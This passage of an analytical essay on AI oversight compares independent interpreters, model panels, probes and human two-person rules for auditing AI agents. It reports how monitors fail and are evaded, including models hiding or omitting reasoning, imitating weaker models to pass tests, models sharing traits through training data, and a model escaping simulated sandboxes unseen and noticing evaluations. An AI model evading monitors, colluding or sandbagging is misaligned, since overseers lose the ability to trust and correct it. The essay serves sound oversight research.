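Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and as many as eight failed on the same test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the mistakes in the code involved more than one program, and programs from both universities shared mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

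Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They concluded that the reliability of N-version programming might be lower than independence predicts, not that the method was useless, and they warned that their result came from one small program. Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

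In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the agent or language didn't remove the overlap. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

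Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting did little about the shared mistake, since the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. A panel of interpreters should likewise be good at outvoting one unreliable member but poor at catching what most members miss.

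### Checking a model's ancestry

Models from different companies may also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no public statement linking the two models. An overseer who put both on a panel because they came from different companies would have gained almost no independent opinion from the second.

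Common ancestry can also let one model pass a trait to another through apparently harmless data, as in the subliminal learning mentioned earlier (Cloud et al., 2025). In the main experiment, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out references to owls. The effect appeared mainly when both models started from the same base model.

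*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. These changes depend on the details of that model. Training the student to reproduce the numbers pushes its activations in nearly the same direction. If the student had the same starting point as the teacher, that direction also corresponds to loving the animal. A model with a different starting point represents things differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't push it towards that preference.

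A developer might train an interpreter on text written by the audited model, perhaps to teach it what that model's work looks like. If the two share a base model, the interpreter could acquire the trait it is supposed to detect, and people reading the training data would find nothing wrong.

It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model (a common method, known as LoRA, that needs less computing power), but not when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also depended on context. In one case, a student named the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50% of its answers when it had the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait,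 but tests can also easily miss a trait that appears only in some contexts.

An interpreter built on a different base model can still pick up another model's biases from its training data. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher model passes on a bias through ordinary answers to open-ended requests. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that such data has passed biases between the Gemma and GPT families, and that filters didn't reliably remove a bias even when the people using them knew what it was. Developers should therefore record which models wrote an interpreter's training data as well as which base model it came from.

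### Which differences help

Using the same model several times adds little. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, and including the second added just 0.11 effective votes to the panel. Changing the prompt didn't help much either. On RewardBench, the errors of judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as those of judges with the same style.

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors in some settings, but the best current models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Among the frontier models that Hossain's team tested, the correlation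 was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. Using different developers is still worthwhile because models can favor their own family, and Awuni and colleagues found that the make-up of a panel changed 18.5% of its verdicts.

Some evidence supports using models with different base architectures. On the larger of Kim's two leaderboards, sharing an architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a developer did. Goel and colleagues caution that even a radically different design, such as Mamba, may not be enough. Different training data could plausibly help, since the leading models all learn from much of the same internet text, but these studies didn't isolate its effect.

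Mixing strong and weak models produced the largest measured gain. The errors of Hossain's frontier and small models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best frontier models alone reached 93.3%.

The average accuracies show why the extra votes added so little. On 1,000 comparisons, a typical frontier model would be wrong on 110. A small model would be right on about 62 of those, but wrong on about 290 of the comparisons that the frontier model got right. When the two disagreed, the small model would be right less than one time in five. It therefore shouldn't have an equal vote, though its disagreements could help a person choose which comparisons to recheck.

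The best theoretical case is for adding a different type of tool. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that adding a monitor helps a set of monitors distinguish more cases only if the new one can tell apart two cases that all the others confuse. Suppose a malicious code change and a routine one have equally innocent descriptions, and every interpreter reads only the descriptions. Adding more interpreters that read the descriptions can't separate the two, even if they come from different companies. A program that runs the code in isolation and records which servers it contacts might be able to.

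The proof shows that a new tool could make the distinction, but not that anyone will use it well. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to fact-checking. It found that model judges working from memory often miss the same false claims. When a panel's approval looks risky, the system therefore checks the claim against outside evidence instead of asking more judges.

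## Can a weaker, trusted model explain a stronger one?

The small models in Hossain's panel made mistakes unlike those of the frontier models, but they also made far more mistakes. Choosing an interpreter involves the same trade-off. An interpreter that resembles the audited model misses less than a very different one, but it is less independent because it is more likely to share the model's aims and blind spots.

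The choice between an interpreter related to the audited model and a weaker, unrelated one depends on how likely the related one is to share a fault with the model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the related interpreter normally catches 90% of problems but catches none if there is a shared fault, while the unrelated one catches 60% either way. If the chance of a shared fault is *q*, the related interpreter catches 0.9(1 − *q*) of problems on average, which is more than 60% when *q* is below one third. An overseer who used both and investigated whatever either one flagged would catch 60% of problems with a shared fault and 96% without one, if the interpreters' misses were independent in the latter case. Nobody knows *q*, so designers look for other reasons to trust an interpreter.

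### Reasons for trust

Developers might trust a model because it is too weak to scheme, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing cooperative. This is a good reason if true, but tests alone can't establish it. Mahran proves that a model can in principle imitate a weaker one so exactly that no test of its behaviour would reveal the difference. Poor test results therefore show weakness only if the model was trying to do well. Developers need other evidence, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Weakness also doesn't prevent failures that involve no scheming. Dingeto's tiny NLAs were surely too weak to scheme, but they still developed private codes.

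Records of each model's base model and training data help a developer avoid an interpreter that shares either with the audited model. Checking them fails when the records are incomplete, or when training data that seems harmless has carried over another model's bias.

Simple tools such as linear classifiers have no aims and can't take part in an agreement. Their weakness is that they cover very little.

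A long record of accurate reports is evidence that an interpreter is competent, whatever its origin. But the record covers only the conditions in which people tested it, and the audited model may since have become more capable. A capable interpreter may also recognise tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's latest findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A good record from such a model may only show how it behaves when it suspects a test. An older, weaker interpreter may be easier to trust in this respect.

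### An observer with the audited model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests the closest possible match between interpreter and audited model by using the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, for both. The model normally answers users as an assistant. The researchers added a second role, the observer, which only answers questions about the assistant. Both roles use the same weights, so the observer has access to the computation behind the assistant's answers as well as the text. The assistant never receives the questions put to the observer or the observer's answers.

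The first stage of training used about 50,000 examples. In half of them, the observer saw a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's answer. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions whose answers were supposed to be true of at least four of the five. In the other half, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to sound like a disappointed museum educator. They then removed the instruction from the record and trained the observer to answer questions about the resulting behaviour.

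The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one task, the observer estimated how often the assistant would show some behaviour if a particular part of the prompt changed. The researchers measured the true rate by running the assistant ten times on the changed prompt. The reward was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* was the observer's estimate and *y* was the true rate. Ignoring a small adjustment to *y*, if the true rate was 30%, an estimate of 20% earned 0.99 and an estimate of 90% earned 0.64. This reward depends on how accurately the observer predicts the assistant's behaviour, whereas an NLA's score depends only on reconstruction. Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant's own answers close to the original model's.

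The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that its training had not covered. They found the correct answers mostly by running the assistant under different conditions. For example, a user described someone who hadn't tipped when collecting food and asked whether that person was in the wrong. The assistant answered no in 14 of 15 runs. When the user also said they thought the person was in the wrong, it answered yes in 4 of 5 runs. The observer saw only a conversation that included the user's opinion and had to judge whether the assistant would have answered differently without it.

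| Reader | Relation to the audited model | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Same weights, separate role | 0.907 |
| Assistant with similar training | The model itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant with general honesty training | The model itself | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, no special training | Unrelated and much larger | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Add-on that reads the model's activations | 0.796 |
| Assistant, no special training | The model itself | 0.776 |
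| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | Unrelated and larger | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | Unrelated and larger | 0.647 |

The observer would misorder about 9 of every 100 pairs of cases, the assistant trained to oversee itself about 12, and the two outside models trained on the same data about 32 and 35.

The gap between 0.907 and 0.877 suggests a separate role helps a little. That fits what Khullar and colleagues found, since the observer describes the assistant in the third person and doesn't judge its own previous turn.

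Access to the weights probably matters, but the poor results of the trained outside models, which the researchers take as evidence for this, exaggerate the benefit. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no special training, did much better than either of them. In one group of tests, the assistant claimed to be human or to have run code that it had never run. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these from the transcript alone, while the trained outside models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. Lack of access to the weights can't explain those low scores, since GLM-5.3 could find the lies in the text. More likely, the training or the answer format impaired the trained models. The paper's appendix gives a best average of 0.663 for Inkling-Small, slightly below the 0.684 in the main results.

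The comparison with GLM-5.3 is better evidence. The observer's largest gains were on questions about how the assistant would have answered in other circumstances. An outside reader has to infer those answers, while the observer uses the same network that would have produced them. In a separate test of predicting the assistant's responses, the two readers with access to the model's internals did better: the activation oracle was right 71% of the time and the observer 63%, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3. But when the observer and GLM-5.3 could reason before judging misconduct, they scored almost the same (0.823 and 0.822). Access to the weights seems to be an advantage, but a larger outside model can sometimes make up for it.

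The experiments didn't include a model with a hidden objective, which is the most important test for collusion, so they don't show that an observer would expose one. If training gave the assistant a hidden aim, that aim would be in the weights that the observer also uses. The researchers think the assistant's tendencies could plausibly spill over to the observer, because training the observer clearly affected the assistant. Direct questions to the assistant became much more informative, with their AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

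An interpreter that shares weights with the audited model may therefore have both the best view of it and the highest *q*, but a developer doesn't have to rely on that interpreter alone. GLM-5.3's AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.848 on the assistant produced by observer training, so adding the observer didn't make the assistant harder for an outside model to interpret.

### Differences a reader can't perceive

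Mahran's theory explains why a weak interpreter can fail even when it is honest. Any reader's report on a transcript *s* depends only on what the reader perceives in it, *P*(*s*), so the reader must give the same report on two transcripts it can't tell apart, where *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′). Suppose an audited model writes two long proofs that are identical except for a subtle error at step 40 of one. A reader that can't follow step 40 will give both proofs the same verdict, so one of its verdicts will be wrong.

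The reader's stated confidence won't reveal this either, because it is also a report and will be the same for both proofs. Mahran concludes that a model can describe tasks it has failed but not distinctions it has never drawn. However, if the reader sees both proofs together, the pair is a new input, and the reader may notice a difference it missed when it read them separately. An overseer could therefore show a weak interpreter a suspect transcript beside a known good one.

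A stronger audited model that knows how the interpreter groups cases can also exploit the grouping. It can choose among actions that the interpreter cannot tell apart, and the interpreter's report will not show which one it chose.

An observer that shares the audited model's weights should draw nearly the same distinctions as the model, so it is well placed to report what the model does knowingly. But it probably also shares the model's blind spots. A weaker, separately trained model might notice what both miss, because its blind spots may be different even though it is less capable overall.

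The theory treats each distinction as either present or absent, while real models tell cases apart with varying reliability. It also can't predict how often a given interpreter will miss something. But it suggests that tools can strengthen a weak interpreter without making it better at scheming. Mahran counts a reader's tools as part of the reader, so a weak model with a proof-checking program could tell the two proofs apart.

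### Weak judges and strong advisers

The usual alternative to a weak interpreter is a strong one that explains its findings to a weaker judge, which may be a person. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with models that are now old. The adviser was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each judge chose between two answers to a question. In some tasks, only the adviser could read the article containing the answer.

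On those tasks, every judge, even a weak model, did best when it could read the article itself instead of relying on a stronger model's account of it. This supports giving a weak, trusted interpreter the raw transcript instead of a stronger interpreter's summary, as long as the weak interpreter can understand the transcript.

The more worrying result is that when the adviser chose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. On the tasks with an article, the adviser chose the right answer 88% of the time. If a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, 88% of the accepted answers will be right, the same share as without a judge. The judge's approval is therefore no evidence that an answer is right, although an overseer who saw two models agree might think it was.

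Kenton and colleagues also found that a judge can be too weak to be useful. Gemma 7B gained nothing even from hearing two strong models argue opposite sides. Asking judges to reason before deciding either made no significant difference or made them less accurate, so a little extra computation does not reliably make up for a lack of ability.

People may do better than these judges when they can question an adviser and combine its answers with their own knowledge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable chat model. They did substantially better with the model's help than without it, and better than the model did alone. This shows that an interpreter can be useful without being fully trustworthy, although an assistant that makes mistakes is an easier case than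 an interpreter that is trying to mislead.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Across a general gap of 400 points, the success rates were:

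| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding planted flaws | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. Backdoor Code is probably the closest to reading an agent's work, and a 10% success rate would be far too low to rely on.

The large differences between games are encouraging in one way, because they suggest that the task matters as well as the capability gap. In the model Engels and colleagues use, a player's skill at a particular game rises with general ability only up to a plateau. An overseer that has reached the plateau doesn't fall further behind at that game as the other player's general ability increases. A weak interpreter should therefore do best on narrow questions it can already answer almost perfectly, such as whether an agent contacted a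 server outside an approved list.

### Less reasoning to read

Weaker models have been able to follow stronger ones partly because the stronger ones write out their reasoning. A weaker model that couldn't work out a plan itself may still understand it when the stronger model describes each step. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends more investment in the method but warns that it might be fragile.

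By December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were declining, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

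AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

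OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra give some reassurance. The model could evade monitors of its reasoning when instructed to, but OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. It suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, if a model can do mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down, that category already includes a lot of work and is likely to grow.

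This trend probably hurts weaker interpreters most, because they often can't reconstruct the missing steps from the actions the way a strong interpreter might. Both can still use the remaining reasoning when they can compare it with evidence the audited model doesn't control. Mahran shows that if a model controls only its reasoning, and the overseer checks that reasoning against every other source, the model can hide only what all the other sources miss. For example, a server log the model can't alter would expose a false account of which servers it contacted, even to a fairly weak interpreter.

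### Tools without aims

As models write down less of their reasoning, overseers have more reason to examine activations directly. A linear probe is about the simplest tool for this. Developers collect activations from examples that they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. For a new activation *h*, the probe's score is

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

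where *w* · *h* means multiplying the two lists together position by position and adding up the results. A probe can't be persuaded by an agent's excuses, and it needs no trust in another language model.

The same simplicity limits what a probe can detect. For example, a probe with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0 gives the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3) the same score of 5, so it can't tell them apart, even if one belongs to an honest answer and the other to a lie. An activation with 5,000 numbers can change in 4,999 independent directions without affecting the score. This illustrates Mahran's argument that a probe can show that a model draws a distinction but generally can't show that it doesn't. A high score from a well-tested probe is therefore a good reason to investigate, while a low score is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

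A probe also finds only what its developers thought to label, a limit that Dingeto's probe shared. Sparse autoencoders cover more because they find features without labelled examples, including some that nobody thought to look for. But they rebuild activations imperfectly, so information can be lost before anyone reads the features. The features also need labels, which usually come from a language model. Unlike the autoencoder, that model might have aims, and it could mislead a reviewer as Lermen's labellers did. An overseer can avoid that problem by having people label a small set of important features, but loses most of the extra coverage.

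These tools seem to work reasonably well on today's models. Taylor, giving a personal view of AISI's May 2026 report on oversight, wrote that investigators can usually find hidden goals that researchers have built into a model, provided the model is aware of them. Taylor named tools that examine the model's internals as one way to find these goals, but warned that present conditions may be easy compared with future ones. A simple tool can't collude with the model it audits, but a more capable model might learn to shape the activations that the tool reads.

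## When does the two-person rule work among people?

An overseer who can't fully trust any single interpreter has the same problem as an organisation that can't fully trust any single employee. Armed forces and banks have dealt with this problem for decades, mainly by making sure nobody can do anything dangerous alone.

The strictest version of the two-person rule applies to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task.

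The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) set out procedures for the two-person rule. Units marked out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task. It was a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. A team member could step out of sight briefly, for instance into a lavatory, if there was nothing to tamper with there. Anyone who saw a wrong act had to try to stop it immediately and then report it.

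The instruction also barred two people with only interim certification from forming a team, and barred a guard who controlled entry to a zone from pairing with someone inside it. A visitor without the right qualifications needed two escorts. A separate Department of Defense directive bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could give them access to a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards, and presumably a partner would find it hard to spot a wrong act by someone who knows this. Hardware can enforce the rule too. *Two-man rule*, a short reference article, gives the example of missile silos with two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both.

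### Dividing the task

Having two people watch every act is expensive, so businesses more often use separation of duties, dividing a task into steps and giving the steps to different people. If one clerk approves suppliers, another confirms deliveries and a third pays invoices, a clerk who invents a supplier still needs someone else to confirm a delivery that never came. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) lists separation of duties second among its practices, together with giving each person only the access the job needs.

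Computer scientists adopted the idea early. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommends locks that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or breach of trust can open them. Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) made separation of duties central to protecting business data from fraud. They accepted that colluding employees could defeat it, and suggested choosing the people for each task at random, so that colluders would be assigned together only by chance. NIST, the US standards agency, includes both separation of duties and two-person approval in its current catalogue of security controls, and advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion.

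It is easy to divide work without getting the benefit of separation of duties. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR divided the reading among Sol agents, but they were all copies of one model.

### How people defeat it

In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) write that the thieves forced both managers to help by taking their families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule would have stopped one corrupt manager acting alone, but it failed here because outsiders could put the same pressure on both.

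Shared motives can also lead people to collude. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, conspired to assassinate her in 1984, months after she had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. One was a long-serving favourite and the other had joined recently. Her security staff had just brought in extra personnel, but only to prepare for an attack from outside.

Bunn and Sagan report that insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated a conspiracy of several insiders as a highly credible threat.

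Collusion is much more common in workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated, and 49% of the frauds involved two or more people.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
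| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that losses rise partly because people working together can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, since a large fraud may need more people. They also can't show how often separation of duties fails, because they leave out the frauds it prevented and those nobody found.

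Median losses were also higher when employees colluded with customers ($372,000) or suppliers ($240,000) than with other employees ($200,000). A partner from another organisation therefore isn't necessarily safe, and the same may be true of an interpreter from a different developer. Tips exposed 43% of all the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Formal controls among people are thus helped a lot by colleagues who notice something odd and report it, but a chain of two interpreters has no equivalent unless its designers add one.

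### Can a second guard make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

One way redundancy can backfire is through a common-mode error, a single fault that makes every component fail. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007) explains this with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but every added engine is one more that could catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, every added guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers.

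Sagan's second reason is social shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the job. The guide to insider threats gives the example of two offices of an FBI-run counterterrorism task force that knew about Major Nidal Hasan's emails to a suspected terrorist before he shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Each office thought the other was monitoring his later messages, but neither was.

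The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. A developer might give an agent wider permissions because two interpreters have approved its work, and those permissions could add more risk than the second interpreter removed.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another but showed how much the conclusion depends on the size of the effect. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the threat, assuming the guards are otherwise independent.

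| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column. For the second guard to add nothing, shirking would have to cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to 50%, since two independent guards who each miss half of all threats together miss a quarter, the same share as one guard at 75%. A drop that large seems unlikely for two people on a dangerous task who can see each other. It seems more plausible for a tired engineer who knows that a model has already checked the work.

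Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force can make a two-person rule possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A larger force can survive a traitor more easily. If one of five guards is helping three attackers, the site is in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty should make little difference. By that reasoning, a two-person team is fragile because a single traitor makes up half of it.

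Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, went further and argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that the common-mode error made security backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode error worse, while overcompensation didn't cause a backfire by itself. But the simulation held the organisation's capacity to supervise its guards fixed while their number grew, which makes infiltration almost bound to increase. The result is better read as a warning to expand supervision along with the guard force.

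Sagan is probably right that adding guards carelessly can reduce security, and his critics are right that a well-designed second check usually helps. The nuclear safety rules are consistent with both views. They require at least two people but also require commanders to keep the total to the minimum the operation needs.

### Six conditions, applied to models

The two-person rule seems to depend on six conditions, drawn partly from official documents and partly from cases where the rule failed. The table gives a rough judgement of how well three kinds of pair meet these conditions when checking an audited model's work.

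| Condition | Two copies of one model | Two models from one developer | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interests | Unlikely | Uncertain | Likely |
| Able to spot a wrong act | Same gaps | Partly different gaps | Person may not keep up |
| Each can see the other's work | Easy to arrange | Easy to arrange | Person sees only a sample |
| Someone else picks the partner | Possible, but all candidates are alike | Possible, with few candidates | Possible |
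| Rotation | Clears memory only | Helps a little | Helps on the person's side |
| Personal consequences | Doubtful | Doubtful | For the person |

Two copies of one model may not have separate interests. If training has given one copy a hidden aim, the other has it too. Even without a hidden aim, copies may favour one another, as most of the models did in the cooperation games that Kundu and colleagues ran. The audited model can also write something in its transcript that misleads the auditor, much as the Northern Bank robbers controlled staff by holding their families hostage, and text that works on one copy will probably work on the other. Two different models from one developer are less alike, but they may share training data and methods, and the developer may prefer a favourable report. A person has no obvious reason to share a model's aims, but the developer's interests still matter if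 it employs that person.

**Competence.** Nuclear teams follow written technical procedures, so a partner can check each action against the next step. An interpreter reading an agent's transcript rarely has such a definite standard, so both members of a pair can be lenient, as both Sol agents were about the malicious pull request. Giving interpreters specific questions with checkable answers would bring them closer to the conditions in which the rule works.

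A person paired with a model may fall far short of this condition. Someone who can't follow the agent's code, or has an hour for a transcript that takes weeks to read, wouldn't qualify as a team member under the Air Force's rules. People may also stop paying attention. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, setting off several alarms. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work. An interpreter that raises too many false alarms could also make the engineer who reads its reports tired of checking them.

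**Mutual visibility** is easier to achieve among models than among people, because an overseer can log everything the models write to each other and give both of them the full transcript. But an interpreter that reads its partner's verdict before the evidence may adopt the partner's mistake. Yellman distinguishes failures like this, which one component induces in another, from failures with a common outside cause. Members of a nuclear team watch what their partner does with the weapon rather than relying on the partner's account of it. Interpreters should likewise examine the transcript before they read each other's conclusions, though this doesn't prevent failures with a common cause such as shared training.

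The two-person rule works better when someone else chooses the partners. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 employees would help to cover up a fraud. If one of them gets a partner at random, the chance that the partner is also willing is 9 in 99, or about 9%. Even asking is risky, because the partner could report it. An employee who can choose a partner avoids most of that risk. Random assignment works because people differ. If one copy of a model would cover up a certain kind of misconduct, nearly every other copy probably would too, so it matters little how the overseer assigns them. Two models from one developer offer somewhat more variety, but the pool is small, and developers often choose the monitors for their own agents. The overseer should choose them instead, preferably from several developers' models.

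The Air Force's banned pairs suggest further limits. A model that decides which transcripts other models read is like the entry guard, so it shouldn't also count as one of the two readers. Two models that nobody yet has good reason to trust are like the two people with interim certification, so their agreement shouldn't replace a trusted reader. The ban on people with Sigma 14 access is harder to apply because a capable model may have learned a great deal about monitoring from its training data, but an overseer can at least avoid giving an interpreter the details of the checks on its own reports.

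**Rotation.** An employee who never takes time off can keep a fraud hidden because nobody else does the job. ACFE lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs associated with the largest losses and the longest-running frauds. Median losses rose with tenure, from $50,000 for employees with less than a year at the organisation to $200,000 for those with more than ten years, though this may be partly because long-serving staff have more authority. Replacing a model with a fresh copy is easy, but it clears only the memory and leaves the model's tendencies unchanged, so a real change of reader requires a different model. When a person and a model work as a pair, rotating the person brings in someone with different experience, who may be more suspicious of a model that their predecessor had come to trust.

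**Personal consequences.** Military personnel who broke the main provisions of the Air Force's instruction violated military law. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases. These threats didn't deter the fraudsters, but they give an honest partner a reason to refuse and report. It is unclear what would give a model such a reason. A developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that deters only a model that anticipates the consequence and cares about it, and designers who want a trusted interpreter would generally prefer one without such long-range concerns. When a person is paired with a model, the person can lose a job or a reputation by approving a false report, but may also fear being fired for reporting something the employer doesn't want to hear.

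## What makes an auditor report instead of colluding?

Someone who checks a colleague's work needs a reason to report wrongdoing that outweighs whatever the colleague can offer for silence. Economists have worked out how strong that reason must be, and much of their work builds on a theory Jean Tirole published in 1986. In it, a principal, such as the owner of a company, employs an agent to do a job and a supervisor to watch the agent. The supervisor may find evidence that would cost the agent money, and the agent can offer a bribe to keep it hidden. In an oversight chain, the overseer is the principal, the interpreter is the supervisor and the audited model is the agent.

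### Outbidding the bribe

In a simple example, a job costs the agent either 200 or 300, and only the agent knows which. The principal wants the work done either way, so without a supervisor it has to pay 300, and an agent with low costs keeps an extra 100. A supervisor sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which lets the principal pay 200 instead. This proof is hard evidence, meaning the supervisor can hide it but can't fake it.

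Let D be what the agent gains if the supervisor hides the proof, which is 100 in this example. The agent would pay up to D for that, but bribes tend to lose value on the way. The agent may have to disguise the payment, or make it as a favour that the supervisor values less than cash. If the supervisor ends up with a fraction k of what the agent gives up, the largest bribe is worth kD to the supervisor. The supervisor will therefore report the proof if

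reward ≥ k × D

With k = 0.5, the reward must be 50, and the principal still saves 50 of the 100. If bribes kept their full value, the reward would have to be 100 and the supervisor would save the principal nothing. In this example, a corruptible supervisor is worth employing only because bribes lose part of their value. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, credits the version with k to a 1992 paper by Tirole. The 1986 original put no cost on side payments.

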